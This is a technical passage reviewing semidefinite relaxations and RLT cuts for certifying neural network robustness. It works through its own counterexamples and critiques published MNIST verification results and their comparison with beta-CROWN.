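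A cut between layers can tighten a bound even in a very small network. Let y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, and let the margin be 5/2 − y − x₁ + x₂. (Two further neurons that are always on can carry the inputs to the last hidden layer.) The true minimum is ½. The triangle relaxation gives −½ and the semidefinite relaxation about 0.19. Adding the single product y(1 − x₁) ≥ 0 raises this to ¼ (own calculation). The product gives P[x₁y] ≤ y, and the ReLU equation then becomes

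P[y²] = P[x₁y] + P[x₂y] ≤ y + P[x₂y].

This is the constraint the neuron would have if x₁ were fixed at 1. The formula for the largest output under the semidefinite relaxation therefore applies with x₁ = 1 and gives y ≤ (1 + x₂ + √(2 + 2x₂))/2. So y + x₁ − x₂ is at most 9/4, reached at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −½.

Within a layer, Lan and colleagues add P[y₁y₂] ≤ U₂y₁, which comes from y₁(U₂ − y₂) ≥ 0. They also add a product that involves the triangle's upper edge. For two inputs, they add P[x₁x₂] ≤ u₂x₁, which is valid only if x₁ cannot be negative. If x₁ is a black pixel, with value 0, its lower limit l₁ is −ε unless one also restricts the perturbed image to legal pixel values. Using x₁ − l₁ as the factor instead of x₁ makes the cut valid. The problem does not affect their experiments, which use only the cuts between layers.

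### The products of two neurons

What the triangle relaxation knows about an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds L and U comes down to three inequalities, one for each side of the triangle. They are y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0, where

t = k(z − L) − y, with k = U/(U − L),

is the distance from the output up to the triangle's upper edge. The bounds on y and z follow from these three. For instance, U − y is a sum of positive multiples of s and t. Multiplying an inequality that already follows from others adds nothing new, so the linear constraints of two neurons yield only nine products that matter. If swapping the two neurons does not count as a difference, these nine fall into six types (own derivation).

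| Product | Linear form | One neuron with itself | Two different neurons | Added by Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output × output | P[y₁y₂] ≥ 0 | Redundant, a square | New | No |
| Slack × slack | P[y₁y₂] + P[z₁z₂] ≥ P[y₁z₂] + P[z₁y₂] | Redundant, a square | New | No |
| Edge × edge | P[t₁y₂] ≤ k₂(P[t₁z₂] − L₂t₁) | Redundant, a square | New | No |
| Output × slack | P[y₁y₂] ≥ P[y₁z₂] | Redundant, the ReLU equation | New | No |
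| Output × edge | P[y₁y₂] ≤ k₂(P[y₁z₂] − L₂y₁) | Redundant, the chord | New | Yes |
| Slack × edge | P[s₁y₂] ≤ k₂(P[s₁z₂] − L₂s₁) | New, a chord for the slack | New | No |

A product is "new" if the layerwise relaxation with the triangle's edge does not imply it. The next table gives a counterexample for each type, using the neurons y₁ = max(0, x₁) and y₂ = max(0, x₂) with inputs between −1 and 1. Each counterexample is the average of two cases and satisfies the relaxation. All of them except the one for output × edge also satisfy all the cuts of Lan and colleagues (own calculation).

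| Product | First case (x₁, x₂; y₁, y₂) | Second case (x₁, x₂; y₁, y₂) | Average of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁y₂ | 0.4, −0.2; 0.4, −0.2 | −0.2, 0.4; −0.2, 0.4 | −0.08 |
| s₁s₂ | 0.4, −0.6; 0, 0 | −0.6, 0.4; 0, 0 | −0.24 |
| t₁t₂ | −1.1, −0.7; 0, 0 | −0.7, −1.1; 0, 0 | −0.0075 |
| y₁s₂ | 1, 1; 1, 0 | −1, −1; 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| y₂t₁ | −0.5, 1; 0.3, 1 | 1, 0; 0.6, 0 | −0.025 |
| s₂t₁ | −0.5, −1; 0.3, 0 | 1, 0; 0.6, 0 | −0.025 |

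Lan and colleagues are right that the output × edge product cuts the feasible region, but it does so only when the output and the edge belong to different neurons. For a single neuron, the product constraint is P[y²] ≤ k(P[yz] − L·y). Replacing P[yz] with P[y²] and rearranging gives P[y²] ≤ U·y, which is the chord. Their other two redundancy claims are too broad in the same way as the one about slacks, because they hold only on the diagonal. The first is that edge × edge is redundant. The second is that semidefiniteness and the chords together imply the lower limits on products of two variables in the same layer, including P[y₁y₂] ≥ 0.

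Not every diagonal product is redundant either. Multiplying a neuron's slack by its own edge gives

P[s²] ≤ −L·s.

This is a chord for the slack, which lies between 0 and −L. The point used against slack × slack also violates it, since the lifted square of each slack is 0.26 there and the slack is 0.1 (own derivation). Neither paper includes this cut.

### A bound that slack × slack improves

A cut can exclude lifted points without changing the minimum margin. Excluding the first counterexample above does not change it, because the counterexample's average inputs (both −0.1) and outputs (both 0) are those of a real network evaluation. So it remains to show that the missing products matter for certification.

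The earlier example with y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the margin 5/2 − y₁ − y₂ and inputs between −1 and 1 shows that they do. Its true minimum is ½, and the semidefinite relaxation gives about 0.09. The point where it attains this value satisfies every cut of Lan and colleagues, so their cuts do not improve the bound. But P[s₁s₂] is about −0.21 there, and requiring P[s₁s₂] ≥ 0 raises the bound to about 0.19 (own derivation):

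1. Let D² = P[(s₁ − s₂)²] and T² = P[(s₁ + s₂)²]. Since T² − D² = 4P[s₁s₂], the cut requires T ≥ D.
2. Adding the ReLU equations P[y₁s₁] = 0 and P[y₂s₂] = 0 gives (D² + T²)/2 + P[x₁(s₁ + s₂)] = P[x₂(s₂ − s₁)]. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most D, because P[x₂²] ≤ 1.
3. The sum of the outputs is y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ + s₁ + s₂. Its lifted square is 4P[x₁²] + 4P[x₁(s₁ + s₂)] + T², which by step 2 is at most 4 + 4D − 2D² − T².
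4. With T ≥ D, this is at most 4 + 4D − 3D², which never exceeds 16/3.

Therefore y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4/√3 (about 2.31), compared with 2.41 without the cut. The relaxation attains the new value, so this product alone does not fully close the gap. The 2022 cuts also omit products of an input's bounds with a slack. The original optimum violates one of the resulting constraints, since P[s₁(1 + x₂)] is about −0.29 there, although both factors are non-negative in the real network.

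### Two copies of one neuron

The output × slack product matters most when two neurons have similar weights. As an extreme case, suppose two identical neurons have outputs y₁ and y₂, both equal to max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, and the margin is y₂ − y₁ + ¼. The outputs are always equal, so the true minimum of the margin is ¼.

At x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows y₁ = ½ and y₂ = 0, which gives a margin of −¼. The semidefinite relaxation has the same minimum. It accepts the point with x = 0, P[x²] = 1, y₁ = P[y₁²] = P[xy₁] = ½, and y₂ and all its products equal to 0. This point is the average of two cases:

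- x = 1, y₁ = 1, y₂ = 0
- x = −1, y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0

Only the first case is wrong, because y₂ should be 1. The relaxation does not exclude the point, because the second neuron's slack averages to 0 over the two cases (−1 in the first and 1 in the second). The cuts of Lan and colleagues do not exclude it either, and neither do the products slack × slack, edge × edge and output × output (own calculation).

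Multiplying the second neuron's slack, y₂ − x, by y₁ removes the cancellation. Since y₁ is 1 in the first case, where the first neuron is on, and 0 in the second, only the first case contributes to the average. The average of y₁(y₂ − x) is −½, so the cut y₁(y₂ − x) ≥ 0 excludes the point.

Together with the same product for the other neuron, this gives the exact answer (own derivation). The two cuts are

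- P[y₁y₂] ≥ P[xy₁] = P[y₁²]
- P[y₁y₂] ≥ P[xy₂] = P[y₂²]

where the equalities are the ReLU equations. Adding the cuts gives P[y₁²] + P[y₂²] − 2P[y₁y₂] ≤ 0. The left-hand side is the lifted square of y₁ − y₂, which semidefiniteness makes non-negative, so it must be zero. Hence y₁ = y₂ in every case, and the minimum margin is ¼.

Ma and Sojoudi include output × slack among the products that the relaxation already contains, which is true of y₁s₁ but not of y₁s₂. Lan and colleagues do not list this type of product.

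### Repeated nonlinearities

DeepSDP's optional constraint for each pair of neurons is a cut of this kind, but it has a different derivation. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, use the fact that all neurons apply the same function. A line through any two points on the graph of the ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1. For two neurons with pre-activations z₁ and z₂, this means

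(y₁ − y₂)((y₁ − y₂) − (z₁ − z₂)) ≤ 0.

Such inequalities have been called constraints for repeated nonlinearities. The same reasoning works for other activation functions whose slope is bounded, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

For the ReLU, the second factor equals s₁ − s₂, so the left-hand side expands to

y₁s₁ + y₂s₂ − y₁s₂ − y₂s₁.

The ReLU equations make the first two terms zero, which leaves y₁s₂ + y₂s₁ ≥ 0. The left side is the sum of the two output × slack products for this pair of neurons. The derivation for two copies of one neuron used only this sum, so DeepSDP with these constraints also gives the exact margin in that case.

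More generally, the inequality requires P[(y₁ − y₂)²] ≤ P[(y₁ − y₂)(z₁ − z₂)], and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

P[(y₁ − y₂)²] ≤ P[(z₁ − z₂)²].

If two neurons in the network have nearly the same pre-activation for every input, their outputs are also nearly the same (own derivation), but a relaxation that treats each neuron separately loses this property.

In DeepSDP, Fazlyab and colleagues impose the inequality for every pair of neurons in the network, including pairs in different layers, and they expect the largest benefit in deep networks. They impose it as an equation when both neurons of a pair are always on, since both slacks are then zero, or always off, since both outputs are then zero. A network with six layers of 200 neurons has 719,400 pairs, of which 119,400 lie within a single layer (own calculation). The layerwise relaxation cannot include most of the others, because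 its matrices contain only products of neurons in the same or neighbouring layers. Azuma and colleagues describe DeepSDP as less accurate than other verification methods, despite its pairwise constraints.

Imposing y₁s₂ ≥ 0 and y₂s₁ ≥ 0 separately, where sᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ, is stricter than requiring only that their sum be nonnegative. For the neurons max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), an example is the equal-weight average of the products at (x₁, x₂; y₁, y₂) = (0.2, 0.6; 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.6, −0.2; −0.2, 0.2). This gives P[y₁s₂] = −0.08 and P[y₂s₁] = 0.08. Their sum is zero, so the point is feasible for DeepSDP, but the separate constraint y₁s₂ ≥ 0 excludes it (own calculation).

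### Products as non-negative entries

In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) obtain most of the missing products without multiplying constraints one pair at a time. They give each neuron's slack its own row in the matrix, next to its output. They also turn each inequality on the inputs into an equation by adding a non-negative slack variable, so that x ≤ u becomes x + r = u with r ≥ 0. Finally, they write each input as the difference of two non-negative variables. After these changes, every variable in the matrix is non-negative.

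Brown and colleagues then require the matrix to be completely positive, meaning a sum of matrices vvᵀ, where each vector v has no negative entries. Every output y and slack s must then be non-negative in each case. The ReLU equation sets the average of the product ys to zero, and non-negative numbers average to zero only if they are all zero. Each case is therefore an actual evaluation of the network, so the average margin cannot be below the network's smallest margin. Brown and colleagues prove that this formulation has the same minimum as the original problem.

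A slack with its own row needs further constraints to keep it equal to y − z in every case, and not only on average. For each linear equation a·v = b, Brown and colleagues therefore add a second constraint that fixes the lifted square of a·v at b². Together the two constraints give

P[(a·v − b)²] = b² − 2b² + b² = 0,

so a·v = b holds in every case. This has the same effect as multiplying the equation by each variable in turn (own derivation). Brown and colleagues describe these constraints as missing from the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues. But that relaxation has no separate slack variable. There s is only an abbreviation for y − z, so the equation holds in every case automatically.

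The exact formulation is convex but no easier to solve, because optimising over completely positive matrices is intractable. Brown and colleagues relax the condition, requiring only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. The two conditions are equivalent for matrices with at most four rows. For larger matrices the relaxed condition is weaker, because some matrices that satisfy it cannot be written as an average of outer products of nonnegative vectors with themselves.

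The entries for two neurons are P[y₁y₂], P[s₁s₂], P[y₁s₂] and P[y₂s₁]. Requiring them to be non-negative imposes the output × output, slack × slack and output × slack products, none of which Lan and colleagues include. Other entries are the products of the input bounds with the outputs and slacks. The basic relaxation omits the triangle's edge, but one can add it in the same way, as an equation with its own slack variable t and the corresponding constraint on its square. The matrix then also contains the products of t with all other variables, so they are non-negative too.

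Brown and colleagues prove this in general. Once every inequality has a slack variable of this kind, multiplying two of the inequalities yields nothing new, because their product is already the entry for the two slack variables. RLT cuts are redundant here because the relaxation already contains all of them, which is almost the opposite of redundancy in Ma and Sojoudi's sense.

The bound can be exact even when the optimal matrix has rank above one. Brown and colleagues give a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 whose output reaches its minimum of −2 at all four corners of the input square. The relaxation returned −2.0002, with a rank-four solution that they could split into four non-negative vectors, one for each corner. Under Zhang's stricter definition, this relaxation would not be tight.

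They also tested the relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output, and used a mixed-integer solver to find the true minima. The relaxation was often exact. Its median error was orders of magnitude smaller than the errors of three earlier semidefinite relaxations. Of these, DeepSDP and the relaxation of Batten and colleagues were sometimes exact, but the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues never was.

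When Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that entries be non-negative, the relative error rose to between 243 and about 51,000. This increase exaggerates the value of products between neurons, because the requirement also covered the product of each input's two bound slacks, (x − l)(u − x). Requiring that product to be non-negative gives the chord, and without the chord nothing limits the lifted squares of the inputs (own derivation). The comparison with the three earlier relaxations is more informative, because they limit these squares in other ways.

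The networks in the other experiments have far more than ten neurons. In a network with six hidden layers of 200 neurons, the outputs and slacks alone form 2,878,800 pairs, each with its own entry that must be non-negative (own calculation).

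## Choosing a subset of the products, and what it achieved

Semidefinite solvers slow down sharply as the number of inequalities grows, so a verifier for larger networks has to choose among the products. Lan and colleagues first add cuts for a neuron's most heavily weighted inputs, and add more only if the bound is still negative.

### How many cuts there are

Two consecutive layers with n and m variables have 3nm McCormick cuts, three for each pair of a variable from the earlier layer and a neuron from the later one. They also have 2m(m − 1) cuts, two for each ordered pair of different neurons in the later layer. When the earlier layer is the network's input, the products of inputs with each other need another n(n − 1) cuts, because the input layer is never the later layer of a pair.

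| Cuts | Formula | 100 neurons feeding 100 | 784 inputs feeding 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the layers | 3nm | 30,000 | 235,200 |
| Within the later layer | 2m(m − 1) | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Between two network inputs | n(n − 1) | – | 613,872 |
| Total | | 49,800 | 868,872 |

About 70% of the cuts for the first pair of layers each involve two pixels. The matrix for these layers has 885 rows and 392,055 distinct entries, less than half the number of cuts (own calculation).

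Lan and colleagues describe a network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons as 9 × 100, because they also count the output layer. The full set for this network has 1,217,472 cuts (own calculation).

### The algorithm

The user first chooses an increasing list of fractions. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each neuron, sort its inputs by the absolute value of their weights, largest first.
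2. Take the first fraction p from the list. For each neuron with n inputs, select the first pn inputs in the sorted order, rounded down.
3. Add the three between-layer cuts for each selected input and solve the layerwise relaxation with them.
4. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, stop, because the network is certified against this rival.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the next fraction. Stop without a certificate when the list runs out.

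For the MNIST networks, Lan and colleagues used the fractions 10% and 20%. A neuron in the first hidden layer gets cuts for 78 pixels and, if that is not enough, for 156. A neuron in a later layer with 100 inputs gets cuts for 10 inputs and, if needed, 20. At 20%, the 9 × 100 network has 88,800 cuts, about 7% of the full set. Before the first solve, the verifier deletes neurons that are always off, which reduces the number of cuts. With nine rival classes and two fractions, one image can require 18 semidefinite programs (own calculation).

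The paper's formula for the total number of cuts leaves out the first pair of layers, although its algorithm includes that pair. The omission is probably a misprint, because the cuts changed the result for a test network with a single hidden layer, which has only that first pair.

### Why large weights come first

Lan and colleagues argue that a neuron depends most on the inputs whose weights are largest in magnitude, so limits on the products with those inputs should shrink the feasible region most. They illustrate this with y = max(0, ½x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) for inputs between 0 and 1. Adding only the cuts for x₂, whose weight is larger in magnitude, gives a region close to the one with all the cuts.

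The ReLU equation explains the effect. In the relaxation it reads

P[y²] = Σ wᵢP[xᵢy] + b·y,

so an error in P[xᵢy] is multiplied by wᵢ. If wᵢ is close to zero, the error hardly matters.

A small example shows how much the choice of products can matter (own calculation). Let y = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, and let the margin be 5/2 − y + x₂. The margin can include x₂ because a neuron that is always on can carry it to the last hidden layer. The difference y − x₂ equals 2x₁ when the neuron is on, which is at most 2, and −x₂ when it is off, which is at most 1. The true minimum margin is therefore 5/2 − 2 = ½.

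| Cuts added to the layerwise relaxation | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| None | 5/2 − √5, about 0.26 |
| Three cuts for x₂, with weight 1 | At most 0.28 |
| Three cuts for x₁, with weight 2 | 0.375 |
| All six | 0.375 |

The improvement to 0.375 comes from y(1 − x₁) ≥ 0, which gives P[x₁y] ≤ y. The ReLU equation then implies P[y²] ≤ 2y + P[x₂y]. Together with semidefiniteness and P[x₂²] ≤ 1, this gives

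y ≤ (2 + x₂ + √(5 + 4x₂))/2.

So y − x₂ is at most 17/8, which it reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −¼. This point also satisfies all the cuts for x₂, so adding them doesn't lower the bound. In this example, the half of the cuts chosen by the ordering rule gives the whole improvement.

The rule does not account for how far each input can vary. Semidefiniteness and the chord together limit the difference between P[xy] and the product of the averages x and y, and this limit is proportional to the width u − l of the input's interval. The possible error in the ReLU equation therefore depends on |w|(u − l), not on |w| alone (own derivation). Suppose a neuron has one input with weight 1 that ranges from 0 to 0.2 and another with weight ½ that ranges from 0 to 4. The rule ranks the first input higher, although |w|(u − l) is 0.2 for the first and 2 for the second. The two orderings agree for pixels, whose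 intervals all have width 2ε, but they can differ in deeper layers.

The order is also fixed before the first solve, so the algorithm never checks which cuts the current solution violates. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, in contrast, find their hull cuts by searching for the most violated inequality. Later semidefinite verifiers add other kinds of constraint. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio) uses linear constraints based on eigenvectors, and Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2023) add a nonlinear constraint.

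### Why the verifier leaves out cuts within a layer

Lan and colleagues derive cuts for pairs of neurons in the same layer but do not use them in their experiments. They explain that weights connect consecutive layers, so no weight indicates which pairs within a layer matter.

The next layer's weights could provide such a ranking. If two outputs y₁ and y₂ feed a neuron with weights w₁ and w₂, the lifted square of that neuron's pre-activation contains the term 2w₁w₂P[y₁y₂]. The semidefinite upper limit on the neuron's output grows with this lifted square, so pairs with a large |w₁w₂| are natural candidates for a high rank (own derivation). Lan and colleagues do not test this.

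The experiments therefore provide no evidence about products of two neurons in the same layer, such as output × slack.

### What the theorems guarantee

The cuts for 20% of the inputs include those for 10%, so using a larger fraction never enlarges the feasible set or lowers the bound. The bound also cannot exceed the true minimum, because RLT cuts are valid.

Lan and colleagues prove two theorems in this way. One is that the original semidefinite bound is at most the layerwise bound, which is at most the bound with cuts, which is at most the true minimum. The other is that the bound never falls from one fraction to the next, whatever fractions the user chooses.

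Both theorems prove only that the relaxation is at least as tight, not that it is strictly tighter. Lan and colleagues call their relaxation provably tighter because the cuts shrink the feasible region, but the minimum can stay the same. This happens whenever the layerwise relaxation is already exact, and also in the earlier example with y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), where none of the paper's cuts improves the bound.

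The theorems also assume the same pre-activation bounds throughout, and they cover only semidefinite relaxations. They do not imply that the verifier certifies more than a branch-and-bound method or a joint relaxation of several neurons. The paper's claim that its method is provably tighter than every earlier approach is therefore too broad.

### Random networks

Lan and colleagues first tested how the bound changes with the fraction of cuts used, which they raised from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They generated random networks with two inputs and two outputs. Four networks had 4, 6, 8 and 10 hidden layers of 15 neurons each, and four others had three layers, with 10, 15, 50 or 100 neurons per hidden layer. For each network, they computed a region that contains every output the network can produce for a given set of inputs. A smaller region means a tighter relaxation.

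The layerwise relaxation was looser in deeper networks, and the cuts helped more there. The first 20% of the cuts brought most of the improvement. Each further step tightened the region less and increased the running time more. Networks of different widths behaved similarly.

These results are the basis for stopping at 20% on MNIST, but the random networks differ from the MNIST ones. The random networks have only two inputs, so 20% rounds down to zero cuts between the inputs and the first hidden layer (own calculation). On MNIST, more than half of the selected cuts are between those layers. Trained weights may also be distributed differently from random ones. Lan and colleagues report no MNIST results above 20%, so it is unclear how many more images a larger fraction would certify.

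### MNIST networks

The main experiment used the first 100 MNIST test images and seven networks. Three are the robustly trained networks of Raghunathan and colleagues, tested at ε = 0.1. The 6 × 100 and 9 × 100 networks had ordinary training. The other two are larger, with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, and were trained with CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds during training so that these bounds become tight.

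Lan and colleagues computed pre-activation bounds with interval arithmetic and with symbolic propagation. Symbolic propagation keeps linear expressions in the inputs, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons and usually gives tighter bounds. The table shows the share of images certified with each kind of bound, with and without the cuts. The times are averages over five images and apply only to interval bounds. A dash means that the paper gives no value.

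| Network | No successful attack | Interval bounds, no cuts | Interval bounds, cuts | Symbolic bounds, no cuts | Symbolic bounds, cuts | Seconds per image, no cuts | Seconds per image, cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adversarial examples | 94% | 80% | 88% | 91% | 94% | 2,164 | 3,622 |
| Trained against a linear relaxation | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 145 | 159 |
| Trained with a gradient bound | 84% | 80% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 4,373 | 11,141 |
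| 6 × 100 | 91% | 60% | 82% | 75% | 90% | 1,900 | 3,297 |
| 9 × 100 | 86% | 22% | 56% | 35% | 70% | 7,119 | 10,800 |
| 8 × 1024, ε = 0.1 | 89% | – | 82% | – | – | 2,932 | 5,883 |
| 8 × 1024, ε = 0.3 | 26% | – | 26% | – | – | 469 | 761 |

The cuts made the verifier 1.1 to 2.5 times slower (own calculation). On the 9 × 100 network, one image took three hours. For the layerwise relaxation on this network, Lan and colleagues reported 7,119 seconds, while Batten and colleagues had reported 470. Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to software techniques that they did not use and that would speed up the verifier with or without the cuts. Looser interval bounds may also contribute, because they leave more neurons unstable.

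The paper is ambiguous about the perturbation size for the 9 × 100 network, but it was probably 0.026. The paper lists the 6 × 100 and 9 × 100 networks together with "ε = 0.026 and ε = 0.015", which reads as 0.015 for the deeper one. However, it also says it uses the same values as earlier work, and Batten and colleagues used 0.026 for both networks. Using 0.015 would invalidate the comparison with earlier results, because a smaller perturbation is easier to certify.

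### Separating the cuts from the pre-activation bounds

On the 9 × 100 network, the certified share is 22% in the weakest configuration, which uses interval bounds without cuts. Adding the cuts raises it to 56%, a gain of 34 percentage points. Replacing the interval bounds with symbolic bounds then raises it by another 14 points to 70%, the share in the strongest configuration. On the 6 × 100 network, the cuts add 22 points and the symbolic bounds another 8 (own calculation).

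The abstract's increase "from 35% to 70%" is between two results with symbolic bounds, so it isolates the effect of the cuts, but the 35% comes from Batten and colleagues' implementation. Two implementations of the same relaxation can give different results. For the network trained with a gradient bound, the relaxation without cuts certifies 80% with interval bounds in the 2022 paper and 84% with symbolic bounds in Batten and colleagues' paper. The symbolic bounds cannot explain this difference, because interval arithmetic is already exact for this network's single hidden layer. The difference in implementation may therefore account for a few of the 35 percentage points gained.

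The cuts therefore have a large and well-supported effect on the 6 × 100 and 9 × 100 networks. They had little room to improve the results on the three robustly trained networks, because the relaxation without cuts was already within 14 points of the upper limit set by the attack with interval bounds, and within 3 points with symbolic bounds.

### The increase from 0% to 82%

The abstract's more striking figure is an increase "from 0% to 82%" on a network of about 10,000 nodes, the 8 × 1024 network at ε = 0.1. According to the paper's table, the triangle relaxation verified 0% of images on this network, as did two earlier semidefinite solvers. The same row lists 80% for plain interval arithmetic, which takes far less computation than any of them.

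The high share for interval arithmetic is to be expected, because CROWN-IBP trains a network to have tight interval bounds. The 80% comes from the survey *SoK* (2020), in which Li, Qi and colleagues found that interval arithmetic certifies many images on networks trained this way, while many of the more elaborate methods fail.

The triangle relaxation's 0% is harder to explain. Interval arithmetic confines each neuron's output to an interval and takes the smallest margin over the resulting box. With the same pre-activation bounds, the triangle relaxation allows only points inside this box, because the triangle's upper edge never rises above the neuron's upper limit. Its lower bound on the margin is at least as high, so it must certify every image that interval arithmetic certifies (own derivation). Certification rates of 0% for the triangle relaxation and 80% for interval arithmetic are therefore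 incompatible if they refer to the same network and perturbation. Different samples of test images could explain a gap of a few percentage points, but not 80. A solver failure or a difference in how the two experiments scaled the images might explain the gap.

The argument also applies to the layerwise relaxation without cuts. Semidefiniteness and the chord keep every output between its bounds, so this relaxation must certify at least as many images as interval arithmetic. If interval arithmetic certifies about 80% of the first 100 images, the cuts can have added only about two percentage points on this network (own derivation). Lan and colleagues report how long the relaxation without cuts took on the large networks but not how many images it certified, so the cuts' contribution there cannot be determined from their results.

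Even the difference between 80% and 82% may be due to chance. A later version of *SoK* describes a protocol with 100 randomly drawn test images, whereas Lan and colleagues used the first 100. If the 2020 figures followed the same protocol, the two percentages come from different images, and the standard error of their difference is about 5.5 percentage points (own calculation). The attack results for the large networks also come from *SoK* and may therefore cover different images, so the match between 26% certified and 26% not successfully attacked at ε = 0.3 does not prove that the verifier certified every robust image.

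The protocol also affects the results of the complete verifiers in that row. A mixed-integer solver certified 67% at ε = 0.1, but the survey's later version allows 60 seconds per image and counts time-outs as failures. The semidefinite verifier took 5,883 seconds per image.

### The comparison with β-CROWN

On the 6 × 100 and 9 × 100 networks, the strongest competitor is β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Beta-CROWN* (2021). It splits unstable neurons into their on and off cases and bounds each case by passing linear bounds backwards through the network. Each split gets a multiplier, β, and any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve β by gradient steps on a GPU and stop at any time. Each case still uses the triangle relaxation, but the method examines so many cases that the combined bound can be much tighter.

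Lan and colleagues copied the β-CROWN results from that paper, which used 1,000 images, so the next table lists each certified share with the share of the same images that survived an attack. PRIMA is a verifier that relaxes several neurons jointly, and the hull cuts are those of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues.

| Verifier | Images | 6 × 100, certified / not attacked | 9 × 100, certified / not attacked | Seconds per image on 9 × 100 |
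|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layerwise with cuts, symbolic bounds | First 100 | 90% / 91% | 70% / 86% | – |
| Layerwise with cuts, interval bounds | First 100 | 82% / 91% | 56% / 86% | 10,800 |
| β-CROWN | 1,000 | 69.9% / 84.2% | 62.0% / 82.0% | 103 |
| PRIMA | 1,000 | 51.0% / 84.2% | 42.8% / 82.0% | 301 |
| Hull cuts | 1,000 | 42.9% / 84.2% | 38.4% / 82.0% | 759 |

The first 100 images appear somewhat easier than the larger set, since fewer attacks succeed on them, although the two papers may also have used attacks of different strength. Dividing each certified share by the share not successfully attacked partly corrects for this. On the 9 × 100 network, this gives 81% for the semidefinite verifier with symbolic bounds, 76% for β-CROWN and 65% for the semidefinite verifier with interval bounds. On the 6 × 100 network, the figures are 99%, 83% and 90%, in the same order (own calculation).

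The symbolic figure is the fairer one to compare with β-CROWN, which also uses tight pre-activation bounds and, for these small networks, spends most of its time budget computing some of them with mixed-integer programming. The lead on the 6 × 100 network is too large to be due to sampling error. The eight-point lead over β-CROWN on the 9 × 100 network could be due to chance, because a 70% share on 100 images has a sampling error of about nine percentage points in either direction at the 95% confidence level (own calculation).

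The verifiers differed much more in time than in the number of images they certified. With interval bounds, the semidefinite verifier took about 105 times as long per image as β-CROWN on the 9 × 100 network and certified a smaller share of images. However, β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor, while Lan and colleagues used a 12-core processor. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still describes semidefinite verifiers as restricted to small models because their computation grows cubically.

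β-CROWN is also a complete verifier that stopped early in this experiment. With three hours per image instead of 103 seconds, it would certify at least as many images and probably more. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same images with the same time limit, so their results do not settle which would certify more of the 9 × 100 network's images.

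## Products along chosen directions and over split intervals

The 2022 cuts multiply a bound on one variable by a bound on another. The same kind of product works for a weighted sum v·x, where the vector v is a direction with one weight for each input and neuron output. If v·x lies between a and b for every allowed input, then (v·x − a)(b − v·x) ≥ 0, and linearising this gives

P[(v·x)²] ≤ (a + b)(v·x) − ab.

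This is the same chord inequality, with v·x in place of a single variable. Its left-hand side is Σ vᵢvⱼP[xᵢxⱼ], so the cut is linear in the entries of the lifted matrix and constrains many products at once.

In the earlier example of maximising x₁x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, semidefiniteness and the chords for x₁ and x₂ gave a bound of ½, but the true maximum is ¼. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 1, so the direction (1, 1) gives the cut P[(x₁ + x₂)²] ≤ x₁ + x₂. Since 4x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² and semidefiniteness makes P[(x₁ − x₂)²] non-negative, we get 4X₁₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Adding this one cut therefore lowers the bound to exactly ¼ (own calculation).

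The cut helps because the constraint limits the sum to 1, whereas the separate ranges of x₁ and x₂ would limit it only to 2. If a and b come from adding up the variables' separate ranges, the cut adds nothing to a semidefinite relaxation with chords. In the vector picture, the chord confines the vector of each xᵢ to a ball. The ball's centre lies on the line of the constant's vector, at the middle of the variable's interval, and its radius is half the interval's width. The vector of v·x therefore lies in a ball around the weighted sum of the centres, whose radius is the sum of the radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The cut imposes the same condition (own derivation). To help, a directional cut therefore needs a tighter range, which can come from the network's other constraints or from splitting.

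### Splitting the interval

As with a single variable, the chord's error is largest halfway between the bounds a and b, where it is ((b − a)/2)². For the interval from −1 to 1, the largest error is 1. Splitting this interval at 0 reduces the largest error to ¼ in each half, and splitting it into k equal pieces reduces the error to 1/k² in each piece.

The chord for one piece of a split interval is not valid on the other pieces, so the verifier has to solve a separate problem for each piece and take the lowest of the bounds. Halving the intervals of m directions gives 2ᵐ problems.

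In the example with y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the margin 5/2 − y₁ − y₂, splitting x₂ at 0 raises the semidefinite bound from about 0.09 to about 0.31 in each half. The true minimum is ½ (own calculation).

### One cut for all the pieces

Ma and Sojoudi, who had dismissed ordinary RLT cuts as redundant, avoid the separate problems in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*. They look for a linear inequality that holds on every piece and add it to a single semidefinite program. For each rival class, their method works as follows:

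1. Solve the semidefinite relaxation. This gives values x for the variables and a matrix X for their products.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of X − xxᵀ whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold. Along such a direction, the lifted square is larger than the true square.
3. For each direction v, solve two more semidefinite programs to find the smallest and largest values of v·x that the relaxation allows.
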